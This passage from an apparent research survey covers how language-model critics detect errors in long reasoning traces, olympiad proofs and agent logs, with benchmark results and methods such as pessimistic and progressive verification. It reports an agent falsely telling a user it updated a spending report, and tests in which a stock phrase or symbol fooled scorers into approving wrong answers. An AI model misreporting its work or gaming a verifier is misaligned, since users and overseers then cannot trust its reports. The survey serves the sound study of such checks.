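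They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, find its own error with the help of a reference solution and write a replacement step, but they did not compare the error locations with human labels. On 334 olympiad-level problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times, continuing from the replacement solved 80 at least once in 32 attempts. Continuing from the original wrong step solved 29, and restarting just before it solved 31. Knowing where to restart therefore helped little without the correction. When the model wrote replacements without a reference solution, continuing from them solved only 47.

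A solver can also recover from an error without correcting it in the trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in traces for grade-school problems. Three models distilled from DeepSeek R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error was never corrected in the trace. With no planted error, the models reached a right answer from a wrong conclusion in the trace less than 2% of the time. Planted errors may therefore be a poor substitute for natural ones, which matters for tests such as the one in *ReasoningLens* (2026), which inserts errors into clean traces because natural errors are unevenly distributed across error types.

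Natural traces with right answers still contain many apparent errors. *Reasoning Jury* had a panel of four open models review 1,920 traces by Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super on problems from the 2026 AIME, a US math competition. The panel reported at least a minor error in 97% of the traces with wrong answers and 33% of those with right ones. Severity separated the two groups better than the number of errors did, since traces with wrong answers had five times as many errors overall but about 14 times as many rated fatal. In one error rated minor, a trace claimed that a certain kind of set cannot contain consecutive numbers, then gave the correct rule in the next step, that it cannot contain three in a row. Nobody checked the panel's findings by hand, so the 33% may include false flags.

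### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark for testing critics on long traces. It has 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The traces average about 4,400 tokens.

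Labelling every short step would have taken too long, so the researchers had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask. Traces had 16 sections on average. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked whether each section was correct and whether it helped reach the answer. For a wrong section, they also recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the solvers' reflections on their own work useless.

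Critics had to list every wrong section. Their score is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision (the share of flagged sections that are wrong), averaged over the traces. This score is not comparable with balanced F1. A process reward model flagged a section if it scored the section more than one standard deviation below the dataset average.

| Model | Type | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General |
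|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Critic | 40.8% | 37.6% | 43.1% | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 37.8% | 33.3% | 38.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Critic | 28.4% | 24.2% | 29.3% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 26.4% | 24.2% | 22.0% | 31.1% | 35.8% |
| o1-mini | Critic | 19.9% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 26.9% |

o1-mini, which had the top score on ProcessBench, caught only 23% of the wrong sections here, so skill at checking short solutions evidently did not guarantee skill with long traces. Critics also did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those under 3,000. Process reward models, which score one section at a time, varied less with length but were generally weaker. Most models recognised calculation errors best and strategy errors worst. DeepSeek R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

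All five models scored higher on science and general reasoning than on mathematics. Precision depends on how common errors are in each group, so these scores do not show that science and general reasoning are easier to check.

Newer models are only modestly better. On 1,226 of the traces, *Reasoning Jury* reports 47.2% for GPT-5.4, 43.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 39.7% for a single run of gpt-oss-120b. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4 accepted about 61% of the sound sections and flagged 62.5% of the flawed ones, where guessing would give 50% on both. Only 17% of its flags matched a label.

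Part of the problem is DeltaBench's scoring program, which counts a section as faulty if annotators marked it either wrong or unhelpful, so a critic loses credit for accepting a section that is correct but unhelpful. Annotators also labelled each section separately, so a critic that followed the definition in *InT* and ignored an error that was later corrected could lose credit for missing it. DeltaBench is therefore a weak measure of how well critics find critical errors.

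One false flag can also lead to many others in a long trace. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a system that marks errors and the steps that depend on them sometimes misjudged an early statement and then flagged a long run of later steps. These inherited flags made up 44% of its false positives, so when many flags appear close together, it makes sense to check the earliest one first.

### Steps in science, logic and other subjects

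In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on simple tasks from BIG-Bench Mistake, the earliest of these benchmarks. Its 2,186 traces cover word sorting, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests critics on harder subjects, with 5,975 questions in fields that include physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. A critic has to judge a solution, locate the first error and explain it, and the explanation counts most toward the score. OpenAI's o1 models did well, while many other leading models of the time did much worse. The o1 models' poor results on DeltaBench are therefore probably due more to the long traces, or to the requirement to find every error, than to the change of subject.

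Checking a scientific argument requires checking its facts as well as its logic. In a sample of DeltaBench's science traces, He and colleagues found that misunderstandings made up 20% of the errors, while gaps in knowledge and faulty reasoning each made up 17%. In mathematics, faulty reasoning was the largest group, at 25%. A critic can test an algebraic step by substitution, but judging a claim about how an enzyme behaves requires knowing the relevant fact or looking it up.

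*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained process reward models based on Qwen3-4B on solutions from 14 subjects, including physics, law, psychology and health, then tested them on 8,360 other solutions. The model trained on step labels located the first error in 77% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 36% of the correct ones, for a balanced F1 of 49%. Weak critics of olympiad solutions, by contrast, usually accept almost everything. This result comes from one small scoring model, so it does not show how a large critic would do on the same material.

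As with the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, some of the apparent misses in scientific subjects may be disagreements about where an argument first goes wrong.

*AbductionBench* (2026), which tests reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation, extends the distinction between corrected and uncorrected errors beyond mathematics. It instructs a model to count contradictions the solver leaves unresolved separately from errors the solver recognises and corrects. Ruling out a hypothesis counts as neither, since the solver may never have claimed it was true. A critic of a medical diagnosis or an investigation needs the same rule, or it will report rejected possibilities as mistakes.

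### Records of software agents

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or editing files. Logging software records its work as spans. Each span records one unit of activity, such as a call to a model or a tool, usually with its input and output, and serves as one step in the trace.

A critic needs this record because an agent's account of an action does not prove what the action did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies that it has updated the report. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. The reply does not reveal the mismatch, so the critic has to compare the saved file with the tool's output.

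The Sauron system looks up the relevant parts of an agent run's record and the final files, then checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol used 637 pairs of agent runs, one with a planted fault and one without. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. A simpler judge that saw only the agent's reply flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. Giving that judge the full record changed the rates to 84% and 13%, so access to the evidence accounted for much of the difference, but not all.

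*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a critic can find errors that arose naturally. It contains 148 records of agents answering research questions or repairing software. Annotators marked 841 errors in these records, from invented tool results to pointless repeated calls. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the location and the type of error with 11% accuracy.

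Sanayei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of annotated errors found.

| Method | Research: span | Research: span and type | Software: span | Software: span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole record | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

Even the better method missed most of the faulty spans in the much longer software records. These figures do not fall when a system flags extra spans, so they do not measure false positives.

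In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) measured the share of flagged spans that matched an annotated error. For GPT-5.4, judging spans separately instead of reading the whole record raised this share from 29% to 82% on the research records and from 7% to 86% on the software records. A system can score well on this measure by flagging only obvious faults. The researchers also work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Still, both studies suggest that a critic locates faults better when it examines a long record in parts.

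*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests something closer to the detection of critical errors. It uses 869 failed agent runs, and an answer is correct only if it identifies the exact step that annotators held responsible for the failure.

### What carries over from mathematics

The ranking of models carries over from written proofs to long reasoning traces better than their scores do. *Reasoning Jury* used the same prompt on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions, and on DeltaBench. GPT-5.4's balanced F1 for single steps or sections was 83.9% on Hard2Verify and 61.8% on DeltaBench. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 73.7% to 58.4% and gpt-oss-120b from about 69% to 56% at best, so the order stayed the same. A strong result on written proofs is therefore a reason to try a critic on traces, but it does not predict how many errors the critic will find. Nearly half of DeltaBench is mathematics, so the drop reflects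 the long traces and the labelling as well as the change of subject.

Models also seem to be more lenient towards their own work when checking long reasoning traces. DeepSeek R1 scored low on its own traces, which is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's leniency towards its own olympiad solutions.

There is much less evidence on whether critics explain errors correctly. *MR-Ben* graded explanations in several subjects, but only for models from 2024, and the newer DeltaBench results measure only whether critics locate errors. In mathematics, critics often reject a flawed proof for incomplete or inaccurate reasons, and these results cannot show whether the same happens in chemistry or law. None of them compares the error a critic picks as critical in a self-correcting trace with the one an expert would pick. Most of the questions also have an agreed answer, which leaves out legal, historical and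 policy arguments where competent readers disagree about whether a step follows.

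## Subtle logical errors that critics miss

Critics of long traces recognised calculation errors best, probably because a wrong sum can be caught by redoing it, without reference to other steps. A subtler error can consist entirely of true statements joined by an invalid inference. To find it, a critic has to check whether a step's conclusion follows from what the earlier steps established.

### Seven kinds of error

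Some solutions prove a claim for one value and then use it for all values. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro to a problem on the 2023 IMO shortlist. The solution showed that an equation between polynomials holds for one input, then treated the two sides as identical and matched their coefficients. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the generalisation. The step is invalid because different polynomials can be equal at one input. For example, x² + 1 and 2x both equal 2 at x = 1, but at x = 0 they equal 1 and 0. Trying a second value often exposes this kind of error.

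Seed-OSS-36B also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that missed a case. The problem, from the 2024 shortlist, asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Only even integers work, so a proof has to rule out every other number. Claude wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β and applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly the fractional parts of a number's multiples spread between 0 and 1. But it considered only odd m with β of at least 2/3. The argument does not cover α = 0.2, for example, where m = 0 and β = 0.2. That number does fail the condition, since the sum for n = 5 is 1. The annotators also objected that Claude never specified the estimate it needed from the theorem or its choice of n. A reader can test a case analysis by picking a few values and looking for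 the case that covers each one.

In a long proof, a solver may prove a lemma and later use a stronger version of it. Barkallah and colleagues found this error in a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d, but a later lemma uses it as if it showed that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. Their system caught the error by checking the later proof against the exact wording of the earlier result.

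A solution can also apply a theorem without checking its conditions. Every continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, but 1/x has none on 0 < x ≤ 1, which is not closed because it excludes 0. Kong and colleagues give the example of a model that asserted uniform convergence for a series solution without establishing the compatibility conditions this requires. A critic can catch such errors by listing the theorem's conditions and looking for the line that establishes each one.

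Step 4 of the square-root solution wrongly assumes that every solution of the squared equation also solves the original, when only the converse is true. The circle proof from VerifierBench also makes an unjustified assumption, that a minimum exists, but this one is less obvious. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer. If we assume that a largest one exists, it can't be any integer n above 1, because n² is larger, so it must be 1.

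A circular argument uses its conclusion, or something equivalent, as a premise. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, a model had to prove that a relation is a partial order. Partway through, it assumed that the relation was a partial order, then derived one of the defining properties from the absence of cycles, which in that setting is equivalent to that property. A classroom example is proving that sin x ÷ x approaches 1 as x approaches 0 by differentiating the numerator and denominator, although the usual derivation of the derivative of sin x depends on that limit. A reader can catch this error by tracing each premise back to its proof.

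A proof can be sound at every step and still prove a different statement from the one required. Kong and colleagues describe a problem about all x with |x| > M for which a model considered only x > M. The difference matters for a function such as e⁻ˣ, which is tiny for large positive x but enormous for large negative x. Checking each step will not reveal this error, so the reader has to compare the conclusion with the original problem.

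### What two critics accepted in VerifierBench

Kong and colleagues classified the errors in the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh and the smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Missing case or derivation | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
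| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Circular argument | 3 | 6 |
| Unsupported assumption or misused theorem | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Kong and colleagues classify leaps, miscalculations, false statements and circular arguments as reasoning errors, and missing parts and wrong references as structural errors. Together, the two groups account for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted and 84% of those that Intern-S2 accepted.

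The most common subtle error is the unjustified leap, a substantial claim made without adequate proof and often introduced by "clearly" or "it follows". The claim may well be true, so looking for a counterexample will not always expose the missing proof.

Kong and colleagues conclude that critics struggle with errors that can only be found by examining the whole argument. The counts only partly support this, because a leap or a miscalculation is often confined to a single step. The counts also do not show which kind of error is hardest to catch, since that depends on how many errors of each kind the critics were given. Some of the missed errors matter little. For example, a reference to the wrong earlier step counts as an error even when the mathematical statement is correct.

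Other evidence does suggest that missing reasoning is unusually hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on chains of reasoning with an omission, a contradiction or an invented fact, and omissions were the hardest for every model to detect. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers read 17 solutions on which their automatic checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker had wrongly accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step. Most of these used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof if completed, so the checker may have given credit for a promising approach.

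### Wording, length and leniency

One proposed cause is that critics respond to confident, well-organised writing. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' grades for university-level proofs with those of experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. *QEDBENCH* also reports that models sometimes rewarded persuasive language that was not logically sound, but inflated scores alone do not show that the wording caused them.

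A better test changes the wording but keeps the content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, describes such a test on a solver that had learned to score higher with a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the solver's responses, 43% of the gain disappeared. The review also covers tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to get a response approved. On average, these tricks raised the share of wrong responses accepted to 81% for Llama-3-70B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1. Wording can therefore cause false approvals, at least in scorers and older models.

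There is less evidence from research proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a critic that read each proof as a whole caught eight of ten flawed ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. Two cases are too few to tell whether the format or the unfamiliar subject caused the misses.

Length probably matters too. GPT-5.4 mini found more errors in the research papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected when it checked them in self-contained blocks. Blocks did not help with the shorter solutions in Hard2Verify, where it found around 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs with or without them. This is consistent with errors being harder to spot in long texts, but the papers also contain harder mathematics. Length does not explain why Seed-OSS-36B accepted a false generalisation within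 a single step.

A third possible cause is a general bias towards acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* reports this bias in most model-based checkers, but not all. One scorer, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39% of correct ones. Strictness does not eliminate missed errors, since GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid VerifierBench proofs and still accepted 112 flawed ones.

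The prompts compared in *Critical or Compliant?* help show whether critics miss errors because they are lenient or because they do not look for them. With a generic prompt, models caught 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, they caught 79% at the same 20% false-flag rate on sound reasoning, so the gain did not come from greater suspicion alone. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. Detection of contradictions and invented facts hardly changed. The models could thus find many of the omissions they had missed with the generic prompt, which did not direct them to look for omissions.

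Users can judge a critic's approval of a step by whether it explains why the step holds. A critic that merely restates the step, as weak critics often do, has given no evidence that it looked for a gap. In a useful approval, the critic identifies the earlier line or theorem that justifies the claim and states which cases the argument covers.

### Checking one's own work

A model that made a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while checking the solution. This is hard to measure because some solvers' errors are more obvious than others'. On Hard2Verify, for instance, the errors Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching were its own, but these were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch. The same problem affects *RiddleBench* (2025), where QwQ-32B flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1% of another model's, because the two sets contained different errors.

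*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) avoids this problem by presenting the same errors either as the model's own output or as outside text. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to correct 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, so the models had the ability to make them. However, the models were continuing their own text, not reviewing a finished solution in a new session.

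Models still seem to miss errors in their own work when they check it in a new session. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs, reports that a model used as both prover and checker in separate calls often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, but gives no error rate. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the effect of a new session on 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. On a score that combines errors found with false flags, Claude got 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which is not a significant difference.

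A different model found partly different errors. Pairing a review by Claude with one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Song's results also concern software and documents, where errors may be quite unlike those in proofs.

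*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides the clearest sign of shared blind spots, using questions about medical images. Six models judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They favoured their own answers, and on average favoured them more when the answers were wrong. Repeating the original mistake while judging would explain this difference, but a general preference for a familiar style would not.

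Different models can also share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the errors of nine frontier judges were so closely correlated that together the judges were worth about two independent votes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for research in economic theory, points out that if the prover and the checker both accept the same flawed lemma, their agreement does not reveal the error.

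### Does a critic need to be able to solve the problem?

Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models write and check proofs, using 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. For the checking task, the models judged 91 existing proofs of the same problems. The table shows four of the models. In its catch rate, a model gets only partial credit if it rejects a flawed proof but explains the rejection poorly.

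| Model | Score for own proofs | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

Better provers tended to catch more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proving and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because several good provers also rejected many valid proofs. Between proving and accepting valid proofs, it was −0.49. With eleven models, a correlation has to be about 0.6 in either direction to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so only the correlation with catching flawed proofs is.

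Even that link may overstate how much proving ability helps. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected almost half of the valid proofs, and a critic that rejects proofs freely will catch more flawed ones whether or not it understands them. A model that can avoid an error in its own proofs can also still miss it when judging others. In a larger set of problems, only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's own 94 failed proofs had a structural error, but as a critic it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors.

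Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested whether the same relationship holds within a single model. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 ProcessBench problems and, separately, looked for the first error in an existing solution to each. Both models checked solutions far more accurately when they had solved the problem correctly. GPT-5's checking accuracy on grade-school problems was 50% when it had solved the problem and 16% when it had not. On competition problems, it was 70% and 25%.

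Much of this gap may have little to do with checking ability. The models judged 73% to 97% of the correct solutions accurately but located the error in at most 10% of the flawed ones, so their accuracy depended mostly on the share of correct solutions, which is usually higher for easier problems. The measurements also look unreliable. GPT-5 supposedly solved only 30.5% of the competition problems, a lower rate than the small Mistral-7B model reached on MATH after training with Math-Shepherd. In an example about tan 315°, GPT-4 described the labelled error exactly but numbered it one step too high, which counted as a miss.

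Still, some individual cases are informative. One problem gives a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 and asks for 1/a + 1/b. GPT-4 could not solve it but correctly accepted a solution that found ab = 43/3 and hence the answer 21/43. Following a sound derivation can be easier than producing one, although a model that accepts most solutions would have accepted this one anyway.

Knowledge of the mathematics is not the only limit. Phan and colleagues, who found that small models often answer correctly despite a planted sum that they never correct in the trace, looked for signs that the models had registered the error. They took 1,000 grade-school questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a planted error. They then compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, in the two final answers:

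v = average of (activations with the error − activations without it)

Adding a multiple of the vector v to the activations made the models better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. When the researchers converted v into the model's vocabulary, it corresponded to words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". They also ruled out memorisation and solving the question afresh as simpler explanations, because the models still recovered on new questions and when the original question was hidden.

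A model may therefore detect a mistake without reporting it. But the experiment used arithmetic slips and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and those models rarely recovered from natural errors. A missing case in an olympiad proof may produce no such signal.

### Invented errors and excessive strictness

A critic may raise a false flag because it misreads the proof, gets the mathematics wrong, or objects to an omission that no competent reader would mind. Huang, Tang and colleagues read apparent false flags on olympiad proofs and found that weak critics are more prone to fabrication.

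For strong critics, the main problem is excessive strictness. Kong and colleagues blamed it for nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false rejections in VerifierBench. In a typical case, a critic rejects a sound stability argument because it uses a standard linear approximation without deriving it. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs, 12 because it was too strict and 5 because the proofs used an unexpected but equivalent formulation. For example, a critic might reject a proof that builds a standard family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same family.

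Conventions that specialists leave unstated cause similar trouble. The step-by-step agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* rejected all 10 flawed proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three involved a group that specialists assume to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The general definition does not guarantee linearity, and the agent did not assume it. A specialist would consider the agent's objection mistaken, though a student might find it useful.

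Nie and colleagues point out that a critic can also raise false flags when it is given too little of the solution. Given only the line "divide both sides by x", it may flag a possible division by zero, even though the first step states that x is positive. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* describes two rejections of another kind, in which the checker faulted solutions for reusing an analogous argument several times.

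*Theorist Toolbox* treats every reported error as a lead that a person must investigate. Common false leads were mismatched conventions and demands for unnecessary generality. The author notes that the person investigating can also make mistakes, but did not measure how often.

The quickest way to investigate a flag is to ask for proof, such as a false statement quoted from the solution, a value for which the step fails, or a case that the argument leaves out. The complaint about step 1 of the square-root solution does not pass this test, because the step holds for every value. The critic has probably invented the error if it quotes words that are not in the solution or overlooks an assumption stated earlier.

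When a critic objects that a step lacks justification, the user can test the objection by trying to write the missing lines. Searching for a counterexample may not settle it, because the step may be true. If the missing lines are routine, the critic is being too strict, but if the user cannot supply them, the critic may have found the hard part of the proof.

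## Checking the same proof several times and in smaller parts

A user who cannot train a critic can still use more computation on each proof by having the critic reason for longer, check the proof several times or check it in parts. How the user combines the results matters as much as the number of checks.

### Longer checks and majority votes

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write before answering. Pandit and colleagues varied it on Hard2Verify, their set of olympiad-level solutions. Going from low to high effort raised balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5% to 74.6% for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7% to 70.9% for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 gained about nine points and reached 86%.

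They also tried replacing one long check with many short ones. They ran gpt-oss-20B 32 times per solution at low effort, drew random groups of 4 to 16 runs and took a majority vote on each step, but the score barely changed. They argue that a critic benefits more from spending longer on each step than from several quick readings, because it has to work through the steps in order.

Voting may also add little because it helps with errors the critic usually catches and hurts with those it usually misses, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a single check catches a certain flaw 40% of the time. At least four of seven independent checks will catch it only 29% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single check. If a single check catches the flaw 70% of the time, the vote catches it 87% of the time. Huang and colleagues also found almost no gain from voting when GPT-5-mini judged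 whole olympiad proofs.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) read repeated judgements of the same proof and found that often at least one had identified a mistake that the majority missed. They then had the model compare its own judgements and pick the best one. On 204 competition proofs, this raised the share of gpt-oss-120B's approvals that were right from 46% to 54%, while its acceptance rate fell from 99% to 91%. Repeated judgements also helped the researchers pick the best of eight proofs by average score, with improvements up to about 30 judgements per proof.

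### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

Pessimistic verification runs several checks and rejects the proof if any one of them finds an error. If one check catches a flaw with probability q and wrongly rejects a correct proof with probability f, then n independent checks give

catch rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ and acceptance rate = (1 − f)ⁿ

The table works this out for q = 40% and f = 5%.

| Checks | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
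|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 56% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 75% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% | 84% |
| 8 | 98% | 34% | 79% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 56% | 61% |

Balanced F1 peaks at four or five checks. After that, few flaws are left to catch, and each new check mostly adds false rejections.

Real checks are not independent, because some errors are harder for a given critic to see than others. Suppose a critic catches half of all flaws 80% of the time and never catches the other half. One check catches 40% of flaws on average, eight catch about 50%, and further checks add almost nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this as a survivorship effect, in which the flawed proofs that survive early checks are the ones this critic tends to pass, so later checks add less and less. The mathematics in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) similarly implies that when error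 rates differ from proof to proof, each further check need not improve the odds that an accepted proof is correct by the same factor.

A model can miss the same error each time it checks a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgements nor providing a reference solution fixed the problem, even though the proofs came from gpt-oss, a much weaker model. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, three simpler checking methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid research proof.

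False rejections also tend to fall on the same proofs, so repeated checks reject fewer correct proofs than they would if the checks were independent. Huang and colleagues measured GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. One check accepted 92% of the correct proofs. If twelve checks had been independent, only 38% of the correct proofs would have passed all of them, and balanced F1 could not have exceeded 55%. Balanced F1 instead rose from 78% to 87%, which is possible only if the acceptance rate stayed above about 76%. The prompt probably helped, since it told the model to pass proofs whose only faults were minor and easy to fix.

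A user can save computation without changing the verdict by running the checks one after another and stopping at the first rejection. With the rates in the table and a limit of eight checks, a flawed proof needs about 2.5 on average and a correct one about 6.7.

The software must also distinguish a rejection from a failed run. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-search system in which three models reviewed a proof. Gemini and GPT rejected it for mathematical reasons. Claude's review never ran because of a technical error, but the system recorded that as a rejection too, so the result looked unanimous. The proof was in fact wrong, but one crash would have been enough to reject a correct proof.

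### Checking parts of a proof

Huang and colleagues call repeated checks of the whole proof the simple variant of pessimistic verification. They also tested two variants in which the critic focuses on smaller parts of the proof.

The vertical variant splits the proof into chunks of up to a set number of lines and checks each chunk once. Each check receives the problem, the whole proof and one chunk, with instructions to look for errors only in that chunk. Small chunks expose subtle errors but waste computation on proofs with obvious errors.

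The progressive variant starts with the whole proof and looks more closely only if it passes:

1. Check the whole proof, and reject it if there is an error.
2. Otherwise, split it in half and check each half, with the full proof still in view.
3. If both halves pass, split them again, and continue until the parts reach a minimum size or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

With three rounds and a minimum size of six lines, a 24-line proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. On the 300 proofs, these settings raised GPT-5-mini's balanced F1 from 78.0% to 84.9%, because a large gain in catch rate outweighed a small loss in acceptance rate. The next table gives the average cost per proof. Its token counts weight input less than output because input is cheaper.

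| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78% | 2,976 | 6 s | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 whole checks | 87% | 35,676 | 79 s | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 85% | 7,147 | 15 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 52% | 3,089 | 13 s | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 whole checks | 77% | 40,666 | 127 s | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 79% | 11,680 | 31 s | $0.005 |

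For GPT-5-mini, progressive checking gets most of the benefit of twelve checks of the whole proof with a fifth of the compute, partly because a proof that fails early needs no further checks. For the same number of extra tokens, both methods also helped more than longer reasoning. Pandit and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped more than repeated checks, but they combined the checks by majority vote. Weaker models tended to gain more in balanced F1 and lose more in acceptance rate.

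Checking a proof in smaller parts can make a critic reject more correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B split competition proofs into steps and judge each step separately, accepting a proof only if every step passed. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the acceptance rate fell from 79% to 36%. The more steps a proof has, the more chances the critic has to wrongly flag one. Even if the critic wrongly flagged only 5% of correct steps, it would reject a correct ten-step proof about 40% of the time, assuming independent judgements.

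One remedy is to confirm each flagged error before rejecting the proof, as Nie and colleagues' system OSVerify does. It checks the whole proof and its parts for errors, always with the full problem and solution in context.

### Rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks

Cutting a proof by line count can separate a claim from the assumptions it needs. Barkallah and colleagues instead have a language model rewrite the proof before checking it, a method they call pseudo-formalization. The rewritten proof consists of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary language. The first four steps of the square-root solution could become two modules:

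- Module 1. Premise: √(x + 7) = x − 5. Conclusion: x = 2 or x = 9. Proof: square both sides, collect terms and factor.
- Module 2. Premise: x = 2 or x = 9. Conclusion: √(x + 7) = x − 5. Proof: squaring preserves equality.

The error is much easier to see in the second module because it swaps the first module's premise and conclusion. A critic can refute the second module by substituting x = 2, without reading anything else.

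For each module, a dependency graph records which other modules' conclusions it uses. A third module concluding that the largest solution is 9 would link to both modules above. The graph must not contain a loop, because then a claim would help to prove itself. A second structure records inherited assumptions, so a lemma in a section that begins "let S be a vector space" doesn't have to repeat the phrase.

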